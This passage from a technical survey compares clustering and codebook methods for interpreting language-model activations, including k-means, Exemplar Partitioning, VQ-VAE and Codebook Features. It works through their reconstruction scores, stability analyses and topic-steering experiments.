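*To Word Senses and Beyond*, a 2024 paper on grouping word occurrences by meaning, notes that k-means also assumes clusters that are nearly spherical and similar in size. Because k-means assigns each point to the centroid at the smallest squared distance, the boundary between two clusters lies halfway between their centroids. Suppose a wide cluster covers −3 to 3 and a narrow one covers 3.5 to 4.5. Centroids at 0 and 4 put the boundary at 2, so k-means assigns the wide cluster's points between 2 and 3 to the narrow cluster.

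We can't choose $K$ just by minimizing reconstruction error, because a larger $K$ always allows a lower error until every activation has its own centroid. One common rule is to pick the "elbow" where the error curve flattens, but the elbow is not well defined. Heimersheim chose 4,096 and 16,384 to match the SAEs in his comparison. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) uses agglomerative clustering with 1,000 groups per layer, a number chosen to avoid many groups that are too broad (more than 1,000 tokens) or too narrow (fewer than five different words). This rule favors clusters that people can read, and another reader could reasonably prefer a different number.

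| | Heimersheim, plain k-means | Qwen experiment | Rumbelow, general-text dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | All 128 | All but the first, up to 512 | 128, without the opening marker |
| Activations for fitting | 100,000 | 1 million | As many as the stopping rule requires |
| Centring | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length | Kept | Set to 1 | Set to 1 |
| $K$ | 4,096 or 16,384 | 64, then split to 2,048 | Set by a distance threshold |

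### Splitting clusters in two

The Qwen experiment builds a tree of clusters to avoid committing to a single $K$. It collects nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 and fits the clusters on a random sample of 1 million. K-means first divides the sample into 64 clusters. K-means with $K = 2$ then splits every cluster in two, for five rounds in total. This gives $64 \times 2^5 = 2{,}048$ clusters, with an average of about 490 sampled activations in each. Each of the 25 million activations gets the label of the nearest of the 2,048 centroids. The label records the path through the tree, so 46.01110 is a descendant of cluster 46.

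Fitting the tree takes little computation. For each activation, one round of flat k-means with 2,048 clusters computes 2,048 distances, while one round at each level of the tree computes 64 at the first level and two at each of the next five, or 74 in total. But if the first level separates two similar activations, no later split can bring them together. The tree also divides each of the 64 first-level clusters into exactly 32 final parts, however varied the cluster is, whereas flat k-means can use more centroids where the error is larger. And a binary split always divides a group in two, even if the group has three natural parts or none.

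Some splits followed recognisable categories. The first 64 clusters included adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster divided into physical things and social or abstract ones. The physical cluster divided into objects and spaces, and the other into concepts and groups. Further down, one branch had separate clusters for the word "in" when it followed a verb, appeared in medical text or began a sentence.

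The verb cluster did not divide into meaningful classes. Its first split left "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. Other splits also put the same tokens in both halves or produced a half with only one word. Clusters below a poor split can still be coherent. For example, one of the final clusters on the verb branch consists of "was" and "were". But other occurrences of these words may lie in the other half, in which case no single cluster contains them all.

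The evidence for these categories is one person's reading of examples, without a count of how many splits made sense. The interface also lists the activations closest to each centroid first, so the names may describe the middle of a cluster better than its edges.

### Exemplar Partitioning

K-means needs $K$ in advance and makes many passes over the stored activations. Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning reads a stream of activations once, and a distance threshold determines how many regions it creates. It is a form of leader clustering, an older method in which the first member of each group represents the group from then on.

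1. Take a sample of activations and compute a centre $\mu$. Its direction is the average of the activations' directions, so long activations count no more than short ones, and its length is the activations' average extent along that direction.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from each activation and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine distances between pairs within each batch of the sample, find the $p$-th percentile in each batch, and average these percentiles. This is the threshold $\theta_p$. With $p = 2$, about 2% of pairs are closer together than the threshold.
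4. Read the main stream in batches, centred and rescaled in the same way. An activation within $\theta_p$ of its nearest exemplar joins that exemplar's region.
5. Apply the same rule among the activations left over. The first becomes a new exemplar, later ones within $\theta_p$ of it join its region, and the rest found further regions.
6. Stop when a whole batch creates no new region.

After that, each new activation gets the label of its nearest exemplar, even if it lies further away than the threshold.

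This rule distributes entries differently from k-means. K-means minimises total error, so a few unusual activations hardly affect the total and may share a centroid with quite different ones. In Exemplar Partitioning, a single activation beyond the threshold starts a new region. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the dictionaries had 203 regions for $p = 10$, 5,129 for $p = 2$ and 20,295 for $p = 1$. The same percentile can give different dictionary sizes across layers and models. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version, $p = 1$ gave only 5,796 regions.

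Rumbelow first considered the more usual choice of representing each region by the running mean of its members. A mean may be a vector that the model never produces, which makes it hard to interpret. It also moves as the region grows, which changes which activations join next. This often produced huge regions that absorbed most of the stream as their means drifted towards the mean of all activations. A mean of varied members is closer to most activations than a typical single member is, so each addition can make the region more likely to take in the next activation. Lloyd's algorithm also moves its means, but it reassigns every activation in every round, whereas a single pass can't undo an earlier assignment.

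A fixed exemplar is a real activation from a known prompt, so two dictionaries built from the same stream can be compared prompt by prompt, even if they are for different models. Rumbelow still stores each region's mean, which detects concepts better than the exemplar does.

The process stops when a batch creates no new regions, which can happen while new regions are still appearing occasionally. In the general-text dictionaries, a batch has 16,384 activations. If one activation in 16,384 would still create a new region, and activations were independent, a batch would have a 37% chance of containing none of these. Rumbelow did not tune the rule and notes that later inputs can still create regions. The final number of regions therefore depends partly on when the process stopped, not only on the text. With the same threshold at layer 20, chat transcripts produced 89 regions, mathematics problems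 54 and code 42, but batches of shorter texts contain fewer activations, which makes stopping early more likely.

### Dependence on the order of the stream

Because exemplars are fixed, the result depends on which activations arrive first. For example, suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 1. If the point at 1 arrives first, the other two join it to form one region. If the point at 0 arrives first, the point at 2 is too far away to join it and starts a second region.

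To measure this effect, Rumbelow built five dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at each of three thresholds, using the same centre but a different shuffled stream for each. Rumbelow then matched the regions of every two dictionaries one to one, so that their means were as similar as possible overall. A region's stability is the average cosine between its mean and those of its partners in the other four dictionaries. Lacking a partner in some dictionary did not lower a region's stability.

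Rumbelow also proposes a score that predicts stability from a single dictionary. For a region with $|C_i|$ members,

$$D_i = \log_{10}\big(|C_i|\, c_i^2\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the length of the average of the members' unit vectors. It is 1 if all members point the same way and falls as they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and $c_i = 0.5$ scores 2.4, and one with five members and $c_i = 0.9$ scores 0.6. Depending on the threshold, the average matched cosine was 0.80 to 0.83 for the highest-scoring fifth of regions and 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth.

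The rank correlation between $D_i$ and stability was about 0.68. Most of this comes from region size, since the logarithm of the member count alone correlated with stability at 0.62 to 0.65. Regions whose exemplar was close to their mean were, if anything, slightly less stable. Rumbelow attributes this to areas where activations are evenly spread, so that any exemplar is typical of its surroundings but the boundaries between regions are arbitrary.

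A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, so even the more stable regions shift noticeably when the order changes. Researchers can use the score to set aside the least reliable regions, but it is not the probability that a region will reappear. Similarly, training an SAE from a different random seed gives a different set of entries.

### The cost of building a dictionary

Exemplar Partitioning built the dictionary with 5,796 regions from 3.6 million tokens. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 entries each, were trained on 4 billion tokens, about 1,100 times as many. Rumbelow warns that token counts don't measure computation. Exemplar Partitioning computes distances to all its exemplars, while an SAE optimises an encoder and a decoder.

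Exemplar Partitioning probably still takes less compute than training an SAE. Comparing an activation with $K$ exemplars takes about as many multiplications as running an SAE encoder with $K$ entries, and SAE training adds the decoder and the gradients. But the 4 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used are not the minimum for a useful SAE. Other clustering methods can also use few tokens. The Qwen experiment used k-means to fit 2,048 clusters to 1 million activations, though it went over them repeatedly.

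## Training a codebook inside a network

K-means on stored activations describes a trained network without changing it. The network's outputs don't depend on how well the clusters fit, and later layers can still use information that the centroids leave out. A researcher can instead change the network so that later layers receive only a codebook entry from one part of it. If the network still performs well, the codes contain enough information from that part for the task. But they describe the changed network, which may work differently from the original.

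### The vector-quantization layer

The standard design comes from the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder for images, sound and video that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder network turns the input $x$ into a vector $z_e$. The quantization layer replaces this vector with the nearest of $K$ codes,

$$z_q = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e - e_j \rVert_2$$

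and a decoder network uses $z_q$ to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. This is the nearest-centroid rule of k-means, so $L_0 = 1$ for each vector. A whole input usually becomes many vectors, though. An image of 128 by 128 pixels became a grid of 32 by 32 vectors, each replaced by one of 512 codes, so the decoder received 1,024 codes at once.

The encoder is hard to train because a small change in $z_e$ usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the error doesn't change. The gradient is then zero, and gradient descent can't update the encoder. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at $z_q$ to $z_e$ as if the rounding step weren't there.

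Suppose the codes are the numbers 0 and 1, the encoder outputs 0.4, the decoder returns the code unchanged, and the target is 1. The nearest code is 0, so the squared error is 1. Moving the encoder's output to 0.41 would leave the nearest code, and therefore the error, unchanged. But the gradient of the error with respect to the code is −2, so a larger value would reduce the error. The estimator copies this −2 to the encoder's output. With a step size of 0.1, the output moves to 0.6, where the nearest code is 1 and the error is 0.

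The copied gradient can also point the wrong way. If the target is 0.3, codes 0 and 1 have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.49. The gradient at code 0 is −0.6, which pushes the encoder's output towards the worse code. The estimator is therefore biased, though effective in practice, as *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes.

With squared error for the reconstruction, the full training loss is

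$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e_k \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert_2^2$$

The first term trains the encoder and the decoder. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant. The second term, the codebook loss, therefore moves only the code, towards the encoder outputs assigned to it. The codes need this term because the copied gradient bypasses them. The third term, the commitment loss, moves only the encoder's output, towards its code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing faster than the codes could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta = 0.25$ and found similar results for values between 0.1 and 2.

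The codebook loss is smallest when each code is the mean of its assigned vectors, as in the update step of k-means. One training batch contains only a small sample of these vectors, so an alternative to the codebook loss keeps running totals. If code $i$ receives $n_i$ vectors $z_{i,1}, z_{i,2}, \ldots$ in the current batch, the updates are

$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\, n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma) \sum_j z_{i,j}, \qquad e_i = \frac{m_i}{N_i}$$

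With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value van den Oord and colleagues suggest, a batch's weight halves after about 69 more batches. They describe these moving averages in an appendix but used the codebook loss in their experiments.

Using discrete codes reduced accuracy only slightly. On a standard set of small images, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per dimension to describe an image, and a similar autoencoder with continuous vectors needed 4.51. Van den Oord and colleagues also tested whether the codes for speech matched phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. They trained a model with 128 codes on recordings without phoneme labels, then matched each code to its most frequent phoneme. With 41 possible phonemes, this mapping was correct 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes.

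### Unused codes

Like an unused entry in a top-1 autoencoder, a code that is never the nearest one gets no gradient. Moving averages don't help, because $N_i$ and $m_i$ both shrink by the factor $\gamma$ and their ratio stays the same. The code stays where it is until some encoder output happens to come closest to it. When most codes go unused in this way, the result is called codebook collapse. (The "posterior collapse" that the VQ-VAE avoids is a different failure, in which the decoder ignores what the encoder sends.)

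A common measure of code use is perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the code frequencies. It equals $K$ if all codes are equally frequent and 1 if every input gets the same code. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained a codebook of 400 codes on activations from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With a randomly initialised encoder whose output completely replaced each activation, perplexity started at 1.2, was still 15 after 30 passes through the data, and later rose to 147. When at least half of the encoder's output had to be the original activation, perplexity passed 198 within ten passes and ended at 211.

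Adding codes gave diminishing returns. In a separate comparison, perplexity was 30 for 50 codes, 139 for 400 and 185 for 1,200, so the share of the codebook effectively in use fell from 60% to 15%.

### Codebooks throughout a transformer

*Codebook Features* (2023), by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, applied vector quantization throughout a transformer. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of every attention head, every MLP block, or both. They didn't quantize the residual stream itself, so it can combine many codes even with one active code per codebook.

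Each codebook compares its input $a$ with every code by cosine similarity, picks the $k$ most similar codes and outputs their sum. Each chosen code is added at its fixed length, with no amplitude. With $k = 1$, this is a one-hot dictionary that chooses by angle instead of distance. With larger $k$, the codebook still scores each code separately, so two near-duplicates can both make the top $k$ while a code for another part of the activation is left out.

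Tamkin and colleagues started from a trained model and fine-tuned all its weights together with the codebooks, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(C(a), \mathrm{sg}[a]\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, $C(a)$ is the codebook's output, and $\lambda = 1$. The second term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Without it, the codes could grow and make training unstable, because cosine similarity ignores length. There is no commitment loss. The stop-gradient prevents the second term from changing the network's activations, which Tamkin and colleagues found important for preserving the network's abilities. Unlike in the VQ-VAE, the chosen codes also receive gradients from $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$.

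Fine-tuning the network made a large difference. In a 410-million-parameter model with codebooks on its attention heads, training the network and codebooks together gave 46% accuracy at predicting the next token. Training only the codebooks, with the network frozen, gave 31%. Training them only to reconstruct the frozen network's activations gave 28%. Tamkin and colleagues didn't tune each variant thoroughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But most of the performance seems to depend on the network adapting to its codes, so success after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the original activations were already close to sums of code vectors.

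### A test with known states

Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a finite-state machine so they could check the codes against known features. The machine has 100 states, and from each state it moves to one of ten others with equal probability. Each state appears as two digits, each a separate token. To predict well, the transformer has to combine the two digits and learn which states can follow. It has four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP block, and 128-dimensional activations.

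The table gives the share of state changes in the model's generated sequences that the machine allows. Models with codebooks on both heads and MLP blocks have five codebooks per layer.

| Codebooks on | Active codes per codebook | Active codes per layer | Codebook size | Valid state changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 96.8% |
| Heads | 1 | 4 | 2,000 | 96.4% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 63.7% |
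| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 20 | 2,000 | 76.3% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 80 | 20,000 | 91.5% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 640 | 20,000 | 95.8% |

Restricting each attention head to one code barely reduced performance while the MLP blocks could still output any vector. When each MLP block was also restricted to one code, over a third of the state changes were invalid. Models with more active codes regained the lost performance, but their codebook sizes also varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of active codes. The best of these models is also hardly sparse, since its codebook replaces each head's output of only 32 numbers with a sum of 128 codes.

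Tamkin and colleagues studied the codes of the model with five active codes per layer. In its last three MLP blocks, some codes became active on the second digit of one particular state. Others became active on a particular digit following a particular state, and there are 686 such combinations. An MLP block in this model has only 128 outputs, so it could not represent each of these features with a separate neuron.

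They then used each state code as a detector for its state. Precision is the share of a detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it finds. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes had an average precision of 97.1%, and the best neurons 70.5%. They did not test other directions in the activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, single neurons should do badly even if every state has its own direction, so the result doesn't show that codes are better detectors than directions.

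To test whether the network uses the codes, they replaced the active MLP codes with those of another state and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. Over 500 random pairs of states, the predictions became almost the same as those for the other state. Replacing the codes in only one MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The codes therefore affect the predictions, but the information about a state is spread over several MLP blocks.

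A very high share of codes at the first layer corresponded to a single state, but the share fell at later layers. States that shared a code tended to have similar next-token probabilities, so the later layers may group states by what can follow them. Sharing was unavoidable in the last MLP block, where only 247 of 10,000 codes were active on the test data, fewer than the 686 combinations of state and digit. Most codes in every codebook went unused, yet models that started with fewer codes were less accurate.

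### Language models with codebooks

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models. The smaller had one layer and 21 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. With codebooks on its attention heads and eight active codes per head, it predicted 57.9% of next tokens correctly, compared with 59.3% for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks. With 100 active codes on the MLP block instead, it reached 59.5%.

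The larger model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. In the grouped version, they split the MLP output into 16 parts and gave each part its own codebook, a form of product quantization.

| Model | Active codes per layer | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |
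| 410M, heads, 8 codes each | 128 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, heads, 64 codes each | 1,024 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP blocks, 100 codes each | 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP blocks, 16 groups of 64 codes | 1,024 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With 128 active codes per layer, the model performed about as well as one with fewer than half its parameters. None of these results is evidence for $L_0 = 1$, because every model sums at least 100 codes per layer.

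The codebooks also restrict information less than one might expect from the capacity of a single codebook. Tamkin and colleagues calculate that choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys 91 bits and choosing 100 conveys 804. A vector of 1,024 numbers at four bits each needs 4,096 bits. But the model with 64 active codes per head has 16 codebooks in each layer, which together can convey about 8,900 bits.

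Some of the codes in the 410M model had recognisable meanings. One was active on months after a preposition, another on names beginning with B, and others on years in the 2000s or square units. The children's-story model had codes for fighting, fire and negative emotions. These codes were sometimes active on a neighbouring token instead of the relevant word. The code for fighting, for example, might be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" beside it.

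Tamkin and colleagues wrote text-matching rules for a set of codes with simple meanings in the 410M model and repeated the comparison with neurons. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than the neurons'. The researchers had picked codes that looked interpretable, and they acknowledge that this could favour the codes slightly. In Stanford AI Lab's *codebook features*, a summary of the project, they also concede that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

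### Steering by topic

To find codes for steering, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage and kept those that seemed to track a topic. They switched these codes on at every token while the model generated text. In the 410M model, which had eight active codes per head, they either replaced the least similar code in a head with the topic code or replaced all eight with copies of it.

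Without steering, 2.5% of the texts mentioned video games. The share rose to 55% with one code replaced per head and to 75% with all eight replaced. For football, the figures were 7.5%, 47.5% and 95%. Results for films and songs were similar. Replacing all eight codes involved only 4 to 11 of the model's 384 heads, depending on the topic. In the children's-story model, replacing one code per head raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%.

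These figures come from simple word matching, so any text containing "game" counts as being about video games, and "player" or "league" is enough for football. The steered text was mostly grammatical but often incoherent in the smaller model. The stronger method also reintroduces an amplitude, since adding eight copies of a code gives the same vector at eight times the length. The comparison is with unsteered text, so we don't know whether the codes steer better than adding a direction to the activations would. *Codebook Features* (2024), the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

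### Later codebooks

Later results have been mixed. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested codebooks in agents that learn a model of their environment, the survival game Crafter. They found that codes were inconsistent, that nothing guaranteed a unique code for each concept, and that quantization did little to separate concepts. These agents are very different from language models, but training a codebook with the same objective gives no reason to expect unique codes in language models either.

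*Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (2025) places quantization inside a transformer, where it turns word representations into a finite set of symbols. Other researchers train codebooks on the activations of a frozen language model. Yu and colleagues do this for one layer, then run the training text through again and represent each concept by the average of the encoded vectors that share a code. Because the language model is unchanged, its performance no longer tests whether the codes are sufficient.

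### A codebook between two layers

Garg and colleagues also leave the language model frozen, but their codebook links two of its layers. Their system takes activations from one layer, assigns a code to each word, and predicts the activations four layers later. The two layers are 8 and 12 in BERT and RoBERTa, 28 and 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and 32 and 36 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The idea is that information repeated across layers should end up in one code.

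The encoder mixes the original activation $x$ with a learned transformation of it:

$$z_e = (1 - \alpha)\, x + \alpha\, \mathrm{LN}(Wx + b)$$

LN rescales the transformed vector to a standard mean and spread, and $\alpha$ is learned but can't exceed 0.5. During training, the quantizer samples one of the five nearest codes, with probability proportional to $\exp(-\lVert z_e - e_j \rVert^2 / \tau)$ and a temperature $\tau$ of 1. Moving averages update the codes. Sampling should keep more codes in use, but it raised perplexity only from 207 to 211, probably because the exponential strongly favours the nearest code. If the squared distances to two codes are 10 and 15, the nearer one is 148 times as likely to be sampled.

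The initial codes are random activations, k-means centroids, or spherical k-means centroids rescaled to the average length of their members. On the main test, plain k-means did best in 7 of 12 combinations of model and data set, but the spherical version did slightly better when language models acted as judges. Tamkin and colleagues, however, found no benefit from k-means initialisation.

The decoder is a six-layer transformer that receives both the codes for a whole text and the encoder's outputs before quantization, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the codes. On RoBERTa, different limits on $\alpha$ gave final perplexities of 63 and 211 but the same best prediction error of 0.033. This would make sense if much of the prediction relied on the unquantized input. Garg and colleagues argue that the extra input leaves the codes free for high-level concepts. Removing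 it made the codes more similar to one another in 8 of 9 combinations and worsened results on the main test in 7.

The main test measures the effect of removing a concept. For each text, the researchers find the word that most influences the model's prediction, look up its code, and remove that code's direction from a vector representing the whole text. A classifier trained on the intact vectors then predicts the text's label from the altered vector. The baselines are agglomerative clustering, a VQ-VAE that reconstructs a single layer, and single-layer and cross-layer SAEs. The cross-layer codebook gave the lowest accuracy in 5 of 12 combinations, clustering in 3, the single-layer VQ-VAE in 2, and each SAE in 1.

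The largest effect was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. The reviews have only two labels, so a classifier with no information would score about 50%, while reversing every answer here would give 94.1%. The label was therefore still recoverable from the vectors, and removing the direction had moved most of the vectors to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

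Part of the effect may come from an offset that the codes share. The average cosine similarity between codes was 0.75 for RoBERTa on film reviews and 0.91 on news articles, so removing one code's direction also removes much of this offset. Garg and colleagues checked this by removing other codes that were in use. On film reviews, removing other codes reduced accuracy only to 62%, so the assigned code clearly mattered. On news articles, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 29%, about 70% of the drop that the assigned code caused. The SAEs subtract the data's mean before encoding, so their directions may contain less of the shared offset. This could partly explain why removing them had almost no effect in the two larger models.

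Four language models also served as judges, rating how well each concept explained a prediction on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 1.89 for the cross-layer codebook, 1.82 for the single-layer VQ-VAE, 1.80 for the cross-layer SAE and 1.68 for clustering. The codebook's reported win rate of 66.7% is based on comparisons between two methods' average ratings for a given model and data set, not on which method judges preferred for individual texts. The judges largely agreed on how to rank the methods for toxic comments but not for news articles.

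The human study compared the codebook only with clustering. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film-review sentences and guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or a negative review. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with the codebook's word clouds and 54% with those from clustering. The participants agreed almost perfectly on the codebook's word clouds, so the sample is closer to 19 independent observations than to 266. The difference between the two methods is between four and five sentences out of 19.

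The codes in these experiments also reflect the classification task. RoBERTa's activation for "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative film review and to another in a positive one. Negative reviews contained 91% of the words assigned to the first code, and positive reviews contained 97% of those assigned to the second. Garg and colleagues had already fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify these reviews, so such codes may be less common in a general language model.

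### Do codes avoid arbitrary thresholds?

Garg and colleagues argue that SAEs split a concept across many entries, so researchers need arbitrary thresholds or combinations of entries to isolate it. A codebook gives each activation exactly one code, so researchers don't have to decide how many active entries to examine.

But the boundaries between codes are also thresholds. If two codes are at 0 and 1, activations at 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels, while activations at 0.51 and 1.4 get the same one. The label doesn't show which activations were close to a boundary. The number of codes also affects where the boundaries fall. Garg and colleagues chose 400 as a compromise between forcing concepts to share a code and leaving codes unused.

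They likewise chose how many SAE entries to remove, using ten in their main test and also trying one and five. For BERT on film reviews, the number mattered: accuracy after removal was 69% with one entry, 50% with five and 47% with ten. For the two larger models, removing one, five or ten entries barely changed accuracy. A TopK SAE also had little effect in five of six tests on these models. The number of entries removed therefore doesn't explain most of the SAEs' poor results on the larger models.

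Tamkin and colleagues also favor codes because coefficients can be hard to interpret. A higher coefficient might mean that a feature is stronger or that the network is more certain of it. Codes avoid this ambiguity because they have no coefficients. Researchers could also overlook information in small coefficients, whereas an inactive code contributes exactly zero. A TopK SAE also sets inactive entries to exactly zero, but its active coefficients can still vary. The lack of coefficients does make it harder for codes to represent degrees of a feature such as sentiment. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a network could use separate codes for different degrees or activate several codes at once.

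## How much of an activation one code reconstructs

Testing how well one code describes an ordinary language model's activations means measuring the reconstruction error without changing the model, because a network that has adapted to its codes can work well even if its original activations were nothing like them. Heimersheim did this for k-means in 2025 and compared the results with those of sparse autoencoders. He posted the work on a forum as a weekend experiment and warns that he had not vetted it to the standard of a paper.

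### K-means on Pythia-70M

Heimersheim fitted k-means to the residual stream of Pythia-70M at layers 3 and 4, with 4,096 or 16,384 centroids to match public SAEs for those layers. Both the SAEs and the clusters were scored on web text in passages of 128 tokens. With 1 million activations for fitting, k-means explained these shares of the variance:

| | 4,096 centroids | 16,384 centroids |
|---|---|---|
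| Layer 3 | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Layer 4 | 72.0% | 75.1% |

Vanilla SAEs, which use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, did about as well as k-means. Better SAE designs often explained more than 90% of the variance. Keeping an amplitude for the chosen centroid raised the k-means score slightly. On a logarithmic plot, the results for clustering and SAEs formed a roughly straight line, so k-means scored about what the SAE trend would predict for one active entry. Heimersheim concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

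He also suspected that the SAEs were weak, though they were the best he could find for a model of this size. Another reader asked whether k-means was trained with many passes over its data and the SAEs with only one, which would favour k-means.

### The correction

Heimersheim first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active entries could match it. Readers found two mistakes. The smaller one was that he had not subtracted the mean when computing the total variance. This made the denominator too large, so the error looked too small and his scores were 3 to 8 percentage points too high.

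The larger mistake was that he had compared scores from two different formulas. For activation $n$, let $e_n = \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2$ be the squared error and $v_n = \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2$ the squared distance from the mean. The unexplained share of the variance can then be either of

$$A = \frac{\sum_n e_n}{\sum_n v_n}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \frac{e_n}{v_n}$$

$A$ is the usual definition. $B$ computes a ratio for each activation and averages them, so an activation close to the mean counts as much as one far from it. Heimersheim used $A$ for k-means, but the published SAE scores came from SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders, which used $B$.

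The two formulas can give very different results. Take four one-dimensional activations, −10, −1, 1 and 10, whose mean is 0. K-means with three centroids places them at −10, 0 and 10. The two outer points have no error, and each inner point has a squared error of 1. Formula $A$ gives an unexplained share of $2/202$, so the dictionary explains 99% of the variance. Formula $B$ gives ratios of 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four points, so the dictionary explains 50%. The dictionary reproduces the two large activations exactly but replaces both small ones with the mean.

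Heimersheim considers $A$ the more sensible formula and could not find a natural quantity that $B$ corresponds to. When he computed both for a set of SAEs, they were roughly proportional within each layer, but the ratio between them was different at layers 3 and 4. Either formula can therefore rank SAEs at one layer, if every score uses the same formula.

### Replies from other researchers

Josh Engels, who pointed out the missing mean in the StefanHex thread, had tried to reproduce the result on Pythia and explained only 60% of the variance with his own code. Using Heimersheim's original formula raised the figure to 72%, still lower than Heimersheim's. Engels also pointed to a third convention, which computes the unexplained share separately for each of the 512 coordinates and averages the results. This gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot.

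Engels had first run the comparison on GPT-2, using 3,072 centroids for 768-dimensional activations. K-means explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active entries explained about 95%. K-means therefore left more than twice as much variance unexplained, about 13% compared with 5%. Engels cautioned readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers, which are as informal as Heimersheim's.

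Also on GPT-2, a TopK autoencoder with four active entries had seemed to do only about as well as k-means. Engels thought an SAE with few active entries should do at least as well as clustering, and was suspicious of any that did not. The best top-1 autoencoder already matches k-means with the same number of entries, so if the dictionaries were the same size, the three extra active entries brought no improvement. Poor training is a likely reason, and if so, some comparisons between k-means and SAEs understate what a sum of a few entries can do.

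### Principal components and a cluster

Heimersheim looked for a way to extend clustering to more than one active entry and tried combining it with principal component analysis, or PCA. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. His method records an activation's coordinate along the first $n$ of these directions, subtracts that part, and assigns what remains to a cluster. In the published script, the cluster has an amplitude too. Each component takes the place of one centroid, so the dictionary has 16,384 entries in every row of this table:

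| Principal components | $L_0$ | Variance explained, layer 3 | Variance explained, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (k-means alone) | 1 | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 11 | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| 50 | 51 | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| 100 | 101 | 95.0% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 201 | 97.0% | 92.5% |

This combination did roughly as well as vanilla SAEs with the same $L_0$. The principal components are not sparse features, because every activation uses all of them. If a method that doesn't assume sparse features reconstructs activations as well as a vanilla SAE, the SAE's reconstruction score isn't strong evidence that such features exist. The better SAEs still have an advantage that this argument does not account for.

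The first component added almost nothing, although by definition it is the direction with the most variance, so the clusters must already have described it well. Even adding the exact coordinates along the first ten components reduced the unexplained variance at layer 3 only from 12.6% to 9.9%, so most of what k-means missed was spread thinly over the other 502 directions.

### What 14 bits can explain

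A choice among 16,384 codes conveys 14 bits. Information theory limits how much variance any 14-bit description can explain, and this limit can be used to judge whether 87% is surprising.

The limit is simplest for a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. A description of $R$ bits leaves a mean squared error of at least $\sigma^2 2^{-2R}$, so each additional bit can at best divide the error by four. Real codes do worse than this limit. For example, one bit can select between two codes, and the best pair leaves 36% of the variance, compared with a limit of 25%.

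If an activation has $m$ independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, the best strategy divides the bits equally among them. Each coordinate gets $R/m$ bits, and the share of variance explained is at most

$$1 - 2^{-2R/m}$$

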